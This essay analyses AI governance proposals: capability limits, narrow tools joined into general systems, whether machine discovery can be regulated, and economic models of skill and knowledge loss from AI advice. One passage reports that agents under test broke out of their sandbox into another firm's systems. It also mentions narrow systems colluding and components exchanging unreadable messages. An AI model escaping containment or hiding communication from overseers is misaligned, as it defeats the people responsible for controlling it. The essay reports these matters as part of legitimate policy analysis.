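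| Generality | Weak: replacing each occupation takes a separate system, which only slows the process | Weak: workers lose leverage one occupation at a time | Weak: a narrow tool can replace the skill it was built for | Strong for a single system, but weaker once people join systems together |
| Computing power | Weak: routine work needs little computing | Weak: so does much surveillance and paperwork | Weak: people can rely too heavily on small models | Partial: it holds back the largest systems until better methods need less computing |
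| Discovery | Weak: known methods can replace most workers | Weak: governments can do without people by using known methods | Weak outside research | Partial: people may out-think a system that cannot solve new problems, but known methods can still do great harm |
| Areas of use | Strong within the reserved work, absent elsewhere | Strong if people keep the jobs that rulers depend on, such as policing | Strong where people go on doing the work | Partial: it keeps AI out of some dangerous places if the system stays within its permitted area |

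A limit on AI systems' autonomy does little to protect workers' income. Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 officers to decide benefit claims. Each spends 48 minutes on a claim and decides ten a day, so together they decide 10,000 a day. The ministry then buys software that prepares every decision, and the law requires an officer to approve each one. If approval takes two minutes, an officer can handle 240 claims a day, so the ministry needs only 42 officers and could dismiss the other 958 without breaking the law.

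The remaining 42 officers would have considerable leverage, because they could stop every benefit payment in the country by refusing to sign. But two minutes per claim may not be long enough to find a mistake, and their replacements will never have spent 48 minutes on one. To preserve the officers' jobs and judgement, the law would have to require people to decide the claims themselves. This rule would govern how a ministry uses its staff, and it would work the same way however capable the software became.

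The limits on capability therefore protect best against a sudden loss of control, which is what Aguirre and Bengio mostly had in mind. The limits do much less about the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### A narrow system that replaces an occupation

Suppose a company develops software that drives lorries as well as professional drivers do but can do nothing else. In Aguirre's scheme it would be strong in autonomy and intelligence, so the company would have to register it, make a safety case and admit auditors. The safety case would have to show a low risk of major harm, but nothing in Aguirre's description suggests that unemployment among drivers would count. A ban on discovery would be unlikely to stop the software, because it makes no discoveries. A cap on computing would also be unlikely to stop it, because Aguirre thinks fairly small AI systems can already drive fairly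 reliably. Bengio and his colleagues also accept that narrow agents, such as those that drive, might be safe to operate.

Lorry drivers replaced by automation would lose their bargaining power as well as their wages. When drivers strike, shops run short of food, so employers and ministers have to negotiate with them. A law could preserve that power by requiring a person to drive each lorry. A law that only required a person in the cab would do less, because the passenger's skills would fade and the haulage firm would soon call the job a waste of money.

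Automating driving alone might not reduce human agency very much, because drivers could move to other work, as farm labourers once did. The risk is greater if other companies also automate the work of accountants, radiologists and several hundred other occupations. Together, these systems would amount to broad automation without any general AI, even if each one were licensed and had a good safety record. Aguirre's tiers classify each system by its abilities and the harm it might do, but they don't limit how much of a country's work machines may take over.

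He does expect something like this even if governments prevent AGI, writing that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years", although far fewer jobs would disappear entirely. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he draws on Korinek's modelling, in which wages rise with automation and then collapse. He says preventing AGI would allow higher productivity without the collapse in wages. That holds only if his limits stop automation before wages collapse, and the lorry case suggests that they might not.

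Aguirre doesn't seem to expect the limits to be enough. He also recommends a universal basic income or a basic stock of assets, payments to people whose data trains AI, public ownership of part of the AI industry, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Most of these would help a lorry driver who loses work to automation more directly than a cap on computing would.

### Narrow tools joined into a general system

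A company might also get around a limit on generality by joining narrow tools together. One tool reads contracts, another forecasts demand, a third writes to customers, and a simple program passes the output of each to the next. With 200 such tools, the system could run most of the company's business even though no single tool is general. Drexler's model predicts this kind of assembly.

Aguirre approves of such composite systems if people can follow what passes between the components. The components might work faster if they exchanged messages that people couldn't read, but he would give up that speed. Only the whole system would be highly general and capable, and it would stay under strict control, meaning that people take a central part in the work and make the important decisions. Where a component acts alone, its makers should state the probability of failure and justify that figure,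 as engineers in other safety-critical fields do. He hopes that mathematical proofs will provide the justification, but for now they work only for short programs and simple properties.

His method of counting computing also covers the whole assembly. It counts every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of all the models involved, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Suppose ten models, each trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, pass work along automatically. The total for the final output is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap. If a person substantially rewrites the fifth model's output before the sixth receives it, the count starts again and the total is half as much.

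This would work reasonably well for chains of large models, but hardly at all for chains of small ones. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's computing at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or some 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A company could join nearly five million tools of that size before reaching the cap. To regulate such a system, a regulator would have to test what the joined tools could do and place the whole system in a licensing tier, even if the company had bought the tools separately from 200 suppliers.

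Guarantees for individual tools also give less assurance as more tools are used together. If each of 20 tools has a proven 1% chance of serious failure on a job, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. Problems can arise even when every tool works as its makers promised. A purchasing tool might order more stock because a forecasting tool predicts higher demand, and the forecasting tool might then predict still higher demand because orders are rising. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and his co-authors leave open whether their safety result holds when several predictors interact, and in their 2025 paper they warn that narrow systems might collude.

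The best part of Aguirre's answer is that a person steps in partway through the task. Someone who understands an intermediate result and has the authority to change it can stop a mistake from spreading or the system from carrying out a plan that nobody approved. Regulators would have to make sure the changes were substantive, since a busy employee could satisfy a loosely written rule by editing a sentence and clicking "continue".

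But one person can oversee many tools. If the company once employed 200 specialists and now needs only five people to supervise the software, the company's owners may have excellent control over the system, but the other 195 have no say in what it does, and Aguirre's definition of strict control doesn't require that they have one.

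## Whether discovery can be told apart from automation

A ban on machine discovery makes sense only if regulators can distinguish discovery from the application of known methods, and only if AI systems have not already made discoveries. By late 2026, AI systems had clearly succeeded at scored search, in which people set a goal and a program rates the answers, and had solved many problems that people posed to them. It is less clear whether any system has achieved open-ended discovery, which means choosing new problems and explaining what the answers mean.

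### Problems that people posed

Early claims of AI discovery deserved suspicion. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing research that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on these problems, had missed. Bloom's site listed a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution.

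In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ruled out that kind of mistake with a test called First Proof, which set ten research problems whose solutions were not online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs for all ten, and two survived expert review. OpenAI thought its in-house models had probably solved six. But those models had worked with human experts, and other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six proofs.

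Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then built a stricter test. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked the 68 problems he thought most significant and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August. A model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

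OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, but its success rate varied. It solved one problem in all six tries and another in only one of three. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, almost all of it on failed attempts. Having to use Lean probably lowered the scores too. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines.

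The scores soon went out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. For nearly every result, the model worked as a single agent answering a single prompt. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. That figure is very rough, because some results are only partial and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough.

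Checking has been slower. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

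Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

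It is also disputed how much of that solution came from the machine. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Alpöge later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. OpenAI published the proof, and Inc. Russia reports that two of the people who developed the hypothesis are helping to check it. But outsiders cannot yet judge a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, because OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

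Despite these doubts, it is no longer reasonable to deny that machines can solve hard problems that people pose. Epoch's two benchmark solutions passed an automatic check under conditions that Epoch controlled. If 42% of OpenAI's 372 families have Lean proofs, that is about 156 families. The conclusion would hold even if most of the remaining manuscripts were wrong.

### Who chose the questions

OpenAI's October release may also contain some open-ended discovery. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's query about this, Infobae reports. The company also hasn't published its prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI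 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't tell which questions the model chose and which people chose.

There is much less evidence that the model can explain what its answers mean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

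A badly written proof can still contain a good idea. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. So an AI system can open a line of research that others follow, even if it can't explain why that research is worth doing.

### Zahavy's missing jump

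Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models lack an ability that scientific invention requires. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses a scheme from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference:

- *Deduction* goes from a rule and a case to a result. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash, and that a child has measles, expects a rash.
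- *Induction* goes from cases and results to a rule. After seeing many children with measles and a rash, the doctor concludes that measles causes rashes.
- *Abduction* goes from a surprising result to something that would explain it. Faced with an unexplained rash, the doctor guesses measles or, much more ambitiously, a disease that nobody has described.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the creative leap that abduction requires. His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

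When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, physicists had almost no reason in their data to replace Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found hardly any error to reduce, and might well have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan.

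Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it only works out what follows from premises, and Einstein needed new premises. He got the most important one by imagining a physicist in a lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Since this would feel just like gravity, Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, a claim physicists call the equivalence principle.

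Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also have saved Einstein two years, because in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them, wrongly believing that they contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. A model might even notice that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time. But Zahavy doesn't think it could have come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein reached it by imagining a bodily sensation, and language models work only with text. He suggests giving AI systems "world models", simulated environments where they can act and see what happens, for example by cutting a lift's cable.

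The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this. In Zahavy's scheme, proving an existing conjecture is mainly deduction, which he expected machines to do well. He also tailors his proposal to the physical sciences, although he thinks mathematics needs its own kind of jump.

Zahavy's argument has other weaknesses. It relies on one discovery, and partly on Einstein's statement that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Even if Einstein needed physical intuition, a machine might make the same discovery another way. Zahavy doesn't show that the large amount of text about falling objects and moving lifts contains too little information for that. He also accepts that ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a system infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the explaining half of abduction. In his account, they don't test the physical imagination that gave Einstein something to explain.

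General relativity is also a very high standard. Hardly any working scientist has done anything comparable, so a machine could fall well short of Einstein and still do nearly everything scientists do.

Franceschelli and Musolesi reach a similar view on different grounds in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three forms of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring the possibilities of an existing style or field, and transforming the field so that people can think what they couldn't before. They believe AI agents can combine and explore but can't yet transform, because a language model predicts what is likely to come next in human writing. They apply this view to GPT-5.2's new formula in theoretical physics, which the model found by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. But they make an exception for models whose later training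 has pushed them away from human patterns. Developers commonly train models further by rewarding correct answers, so the exception could cover the systems now doing research.

A model trained only on text would be a clear counterexample to Zahavy if it proposed a new physical principle, with no glaring anomaly to prompt it, and used that principle to make a prediction that experiments later confirmed. Passing Altman's quantum gravity test, which Deutsch accepted as evidence of general intelligence, would probably qualify if the model had learned only from text.

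Researchers could also run a historical version of the test by training a model only on text written before 1907 and asking it about gravity. If it came up with the equivalence principle, Zahavy would be wrong about his own example. A failure would be less informative, because there may not be enough text from before 1907 to train a strong model. It would be good evidence for his view if a text-only model failed and an equally capable model with a simulated world succeeded.

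### Could a regulator test for it?

A regulator would have to decide before a system's release whether it could make discoveries. Epoch's benchmark is a sensible starting point, since it uses problems that nobody had solved, a fixed budget and automatic checking. But a low score on it doesn't show that a system can't make discoveries. GPT-5.5 solved none of the 68 problems, yet the older GPT-5.2 had already produced its new formula in physics. The score also depends on how much the tester spends, as Astra's three extra solutions show, so a company that wanted approval would have reason to prefer a small budget.

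The regulator would also need to know what people already know. Bloom has catalogued more than a thousand Erdős problems but was unaware of published answers to ten of them. The regulator would have to do better, and in chemistry, law and engineering as well. It would also keep running out of questions, because once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. A quarter of Epoch's problems had been used up by the end of October.

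Open-ended discovery would be even harder to test for. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that nobody can design a general test for transformational creativity, because the designer would need transformational creativity to anticipate how the system might depart from existing ideas. They expect people to recognise such creativity only afterwards, perhaps when agents invent a new kind of geometry or an unprecedented artistic style. By then, a rule meant to prevent such systems would have failed at least once.

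Patent law's test for inventions is poorly suited to setting a capability limit. Patent offices decide whether an invention is new, useful, and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. But they examine finished inventions one at a time, whereas a capability limit requires a judgement about everything a system might produce. The patent standard would also be far too strict, because inventors get patents for modest improvements to bottle caps and door hinges, and few people fear losing control of society to a machine that can make such improvements.

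Ordinary work is full of discoveries even smaller than these. Suppose a company uses AI to maintain 400 bridges, and a bearing on one of them wears out in two years instead of 20. The software finds that vibration from a nearby railway is the cause and designs a damper. Nobody knew the cause or the remedy before. A regulator could exempt findings about a single bridge. But the software might then fit the same damper to 30 other bridges near railways, and it would then have invented a method.

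Medicine has the same problem. A doctor whose patient has an unusual combination of illnesses may have to try a treatment that no textbook describes and adjust it as she sees the effects. If it works, she has learned something that may help the next such patient. The boundary between discovery and automation is even less clear in software because, as Franceschelli and Musolesi note, recent agents can write new tools as they go.

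A strict ban on discovery would stop machines from doing much of the engineering and medicine that the ban was supposed to make safe to automate. A lenient ban would allow thousands of small discoveries, some of which would add up to large ones. Even in mathematics, the First Proof problems were mostly lemmas, the small technical results that researchers need to reach bigger ones.

Regulating what companies do with their systems would be easier. In September an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence recommended that leading AI companies not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. An inspector could check compliance from a company's records, without any theory of creativity. But OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after the recommendations appeared, and said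 it had drawn on the group's advice. A rule about use would also leave the capability available to anyone who chose to break the rule.

### Did agents need discovery to exceed their instructions?

In 2026 AI agents sometimes went beyond what their developers had authorised. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the technology firm Hugging Face. An agent doesn't need open-ended discovery to do something like this. People break into computers every day with long-known methods, and an agent that has read about those methods can combine them.

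An agent might also find a flaw that nobody knew about, which would count as a discovery. But this would be the same kind of achievement as solving a posed problem, since the agent has a definite target and can tell whether it got in. Episodes like this are therefore evidence against the idea that people can foresee and contain any system incapable of open-ended discovery. They bear less on the narrower claim that a sudden and *permanent* loss of control would require discovery, because in the July case people found out what had happened and investigated it.

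### Where this leaves the discovery argument

Anyone who thinks human agency is safe until machines can make discoveries now has to say which discoveries count. If solving problems that people have posed is enough, machines can already do it, and it is too late for a society to protect itself by preventing them from gaining that ability.

Mathematicians are among the first people to experience this. The advisory group warned that companies using their own internal models could get ahead of everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their discipline. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the October release "a demonstration of power". That description is fair, but the power belongs to OpenAI, which decided which results to publish and when, and kept the model to itself. This supports the view that whoever produces new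 knowledge gains influence, provided the machine's owner counts as the producer.

If only open-ended discovery counts, the argument still holds, because no system has clearly managed it. But that offers limited protection, because machines may learn to choose their own problems before they learn to explain the answers. A model that chose its own questions and answered them with proofs nobody could follow would still fall short of open-ended discovery. Yet people would have less influence over its research than over that of a model that explained itself, because they would find it harder to object, correct mistakes or suggest a different direction. If mathematicians are right that OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions, October's less readable manuscripts may be early examples of such research.

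## What relying on AI does to skill, judgement and shared knowledge

People can question or correct a machine's work only if they know enough to follow it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that AI could erode this knowledge just by giving people good advice, even if it makes no discoveries itself. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated their working paper in February 2026. It presents a mathematical model and no data of its own. Other researchers have separately tested some of the links in the model, mostly by taking AI away from people and measuring how well they perform without it.

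### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular patient. She works through a difficult case to learn about the patient. She also learns a little about medicine, which her colleagues may pick up from her, but their benefit doesn't affect how hard she works.

If an AI system diagnoses a patient for a doctor, she has much less reason to work through the case herself, and her colleagues lose what they would have learned from her work. Once most doctors rely on AI this way, the general knowledge they share stops keeping up with new diseases and treatments. Even if the AI's advice remains accurate, people who no longer understand medicine can't make good use of it.

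The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's errors. P(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X is close enough to be useful. A precision of 1, for example, gives a 68% chance. In simplified notation, the main equations are:

Y = p + k × e + A

payoff = a × P(X) + b × P(X) × P(Y) − e^α ÷ α

next X = 1 ÷ [D + 1 ÷ (X + n × e)]

X is the community's general knowledge and Y is a person's knowledge of their own situation. Y comes from what the person knows without trying (p), what they learn through effort (k × e), and the accuracy of AI advice (A). In the payoff, a is the value of getting the general part right and b is the extra value of getting both parts right, with a + b = 1. The last term is the burden of effort, which rises faster if α is larger. D is how fast general knowledge goes out of date, and n is how much each unit of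 effort adds to general knowledge, which is larger when people pool more of what they learn.

People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

e^(α−1) = b × k × P(X) × P′(Y)

P′(Y) measures how much a little more personal knowledge improves a person's chances. This benefit shrinks as Y rises, so better AI advice reduces effort. More general knowledge increases effort because it makes personal knowledge more useful.

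This can create a tipping point. When general knowledge (X) is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X raised to the power 1 ÷ (2(α − 1)). If α is below 1.25, a 1% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%, and the power in that formula is greater than 2. In that case, once X is small enough, effort falls faster than the amount needed, and X shrinks to nothing. Above some critical accuracy of AI advice, this happens even to a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge.

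### Why welfare can peak at an intermediate accuracy

Suppose a decision succeeds only if both parts are right, so that a = 0 and b = 1. Let α = 1.2, p = 0.5, k = 2, D = 0.25 and n = 1,000. These values are invented. The table shows the state a well-informed community would eventually settle into at each level of AI accuracy. Net benefit is the chance of success minus the cost of effort.

| Accuracy of AI advice (A) | Effort | General part right | Personal part right | Net benefit |
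|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.103 | 95% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 94% | 67% | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.006 | 90% | 73% | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.0006 | 75% | 78% | 0.58 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 79% | 0 |

Welfare peaks at an accuracy of about 0.7, and general knowledge collapses once accuracy reaches just under 1.1. At 1.0, the community can keep its knowledge only if it starts with enough. If people's chance of getting the general part right fell below about a quarter, the community would gradually lose its knowledge.

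The peak occurs because a small increase in accuracy has two effects on long-run welfare:

change in welfare = b × P(X) × P′(Y) − (fall in P(X)) × [a + b × P(Y)]

The first term is the gain from better advice, which shrinks as advice improves because correcting the last few errors adds little. The second term is the loss from declining general knowledge, which grows relative to the gain because each further loss hurts more when knowledge is scarce. The change in effort doesn't need its own term, since people have already chosen the effort that suits them best. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that welfare has a single peak as long as people know a certain minimum about their own situation without trying. In some cases welfare peaks with no AI advice, so any amount lowers it in the long run.

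This result doesn't depend on the tipping point. If α is above 1.25, general knowledge declines smoothly as advice improves, but welfare still falls towards zero if accuracy keeps rising.

The harm may take a long time to appear. Suppose the invented community has never used AI and then gets advice with an accuracy of 2, well past the critical level. The first cohort inherits excellent general knowledge and gets excellent advice, so its net benefit rises from 0.52 to 0.84. The next five cohorts get 0.74, 0.67, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.52. The seventh gets 0.49 and is the first to be worse off than if AI had never arrived. Anyone who compared AI users with non-users in the early years would correctly conclude that AI was helping the users.

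### A moratorium, a cap and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can make AI advice less accurate by adding random errors to it. Where a tipping point exists, the best long-run policy starts with a temporary moratorium on AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves until general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows AI advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level where welfare peaks. In the example, people would be right about their own situation 73% of the time under the cap, compared with 89% using uncapped advice with an accuracy of 2.

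The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes both phases as necessary. But in the paper it summarizes, a community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium, and the cap changes nothing if AI is less accurate than the cap allows. The moratorium can also come too late, because a community whose knowledge has fallen far enough may not recover even without AI.

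The case for the policy depends on a questionable measure of welfare. The paper averages welfare over an infinite future, so a loss to any one cohort doesn't affect the result. If the invented community imposed its moratorium on the sixth cohort, general knowledge would recover almost completely within one period, but that cohort's net benefit would be 0.31 instead of 0.52. If these were medical decisions, some patients would die so that later patients could have better doctors. A government might accept that trade, but it would have to justify it to the patients put at risk.

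Pooling human knowledge more widely helps without making anyone's advice worse. If ten communities like the one in the example shared what they learned, n would be 10,000. At an AI accuracy of 1.0, people would then get the general part right 93% of the time instead of 75%, and net benefit would rise from 0.58 to 0.73. The critical accuracy would rise from about 1.1 to about 1.7. Each person's effort would add to a larger shared stock of knowledge, which would make further effort more worthwhile.

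In very large communities, the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of community size, so each tenfold increase in size raises it by about the same amount. If AI keeps improving, pooling alone may only delay the decline.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The model assumes that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. That is plausible for a doctor who has to interpret a diagnosis, but a driver can follow a satnav without being able to read a map. If decisions succeeded whenever the personal part was right, the bottom row of the table would have the highest chance of success, 79%, even though general knowledge has vanished there.

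The drivers would still depend completely on the satnav. Welfare in the model measures whether decisions turn out well, not whether people understand them or could have made them differently. An AI system that also supplied the general knowledge could restore welfare while leaving people with even less individual agency.

The model's result also depends on learners adjusting their effort to the reward. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and live for one period, so generations never overlap. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to teach, check and record knowledge, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do it. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution lived past their childbearing years and helped younger relatives survive. With even a few such people in the model, general knowledge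 could no longer fall to zero.

With the example's invented values, this objection removes the case for making advice worse, even if the group of experts is small. Suppose experts add just 1% as much general knowledge in each period as the whole community added before AI. At an accuracy of 1.1, people then get the general part right 83% of the time instead of never, and net benefit is 0.66 instead of 0. At an accuracy of 2, net benefit is 0.70, which is higher than the best result under a cap in the original example.

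But today's senior doctors learned their judgement by working through thousands of cases when they were young. If young doctors stop doing that, there will be fewer experts a generation later, and the steady 1% will shrink too. Robbins has a good answer to total collapse but not to slow erosion, unless institutions deliberately train people whose job is to maintain what others know.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, July 2026) similarly objects that AI in the model can use general knowledge but not produce it, although AlphaFold's protein structures have plainly added to biology. The paper also suggests that AI could help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a clinician's notes on a hard case into a publishable report. Acemoglu and his co-authors do consider AI-made knowledge in an extension of the model, where it stops general knowledge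 from falling to zero, but the stock still declines as personal advice becomes more accurate.

In this model, discovery by machines makes collapse less likely, so banning it would remove one source of protection. That protection works only if people can absorb what the machines find. In the equations, everyone in a community learns whatever becomes public, but mathematicians' complaints about OpenAI's unreadable proofs suggest that this assumption may not hold.

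The tipping point requires people to respond very strongly to incentives. With α = 1.2, halving the reward for learning would cut effort by about 97%. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this response. They expect it to be weaker among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability keep them learning. A sudden collapse therefore looks unlikely in licensed professions. It is easier to imagine in hobbies, small businesses and informal trades, where nobody checks what people know.

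Kallel and El Louadi also note that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories. They take the long record of false alarms as a reason for caution but not a refutation, because earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself. Their own simplified version of the model adds a feedback loop in which AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. They treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction, but the original equations hold the accuracy of advice fixed. Advice that stayed accurate would therefore count against their version but not the original.

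The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The model predicts this decline, since a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no answer for others to find. But the discussions may have moved to company wikis and private chats, in which case people are still learning and only the public record has shrunk.

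### Skill can decline without any effect on others

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds a similar paradox in a second model, which does not include shared knowledge. It assumes that people gain skill through effort and lose it over time. In this model, AI assistance raises output at any given level of skill, but it also reduces effort, so fewer people become highly skilled.

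Suppose skilled workers produce 10 units each, unskilled workers produce 4, and 60% of workers are skilled. Average output is 7.6. Better AI raises those figures to 11 and 5, but eventually only 30% of workers are skilled, and average output falls to 6.8. Every worker produces more than someone with the same skill used to, and the workforce as a whole produces less. (These figures are also invented.)

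Aouad and his co-authors find that the decline occurs only when skills fade quickly, so it is more likely for a new programming tool than for basic arithmetic. Most of their results still hold if people take their future skills into account, so shortsightedness alone doesn't explain the problem. They also describe a danger from unreliable AI. If people decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI has succeeded, an AI that performs better when it succeeds can make them work less every time, including when it fails.

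### What happens when the AI is taken away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a short period of AI help affects what people do without it. In their first experiment, they recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5, which had been given the answers, on the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

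Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, where weak participants could copy the answers. In the second experiment, with 667 recruits, they fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. Liu and her colleagues report the same pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

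The participants probably missed some practice and got used to quick answers, rather than forgetting how to add fractions in ten minutes. They also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their score. The trials show that AI help can reduce effort and practice almost immediately, but not how much skill people lose over years.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference might reflect the kind of person who asks for hints, though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems beforehand.

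Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available marks (the paper says 17%), and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

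Scores within the AI group also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that people can use AI for a task and still learn from it.

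In the first pilot study for this trial, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a proper control group. An employer who told trainees to practise without AI would probably have the same difficulty.

Liu and her colleagues cite similar evidence from schools. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students towards the answer reduced the harm but didn't remove it. But Aouad and his co-authors list several studies in which AI improved learning, especially through personalised examples. They add that AI tutors may help most where students have little access to human teachers. Those students would otherwise get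 no help, whereas AI in a well-staffed classroom may replace better teaching.

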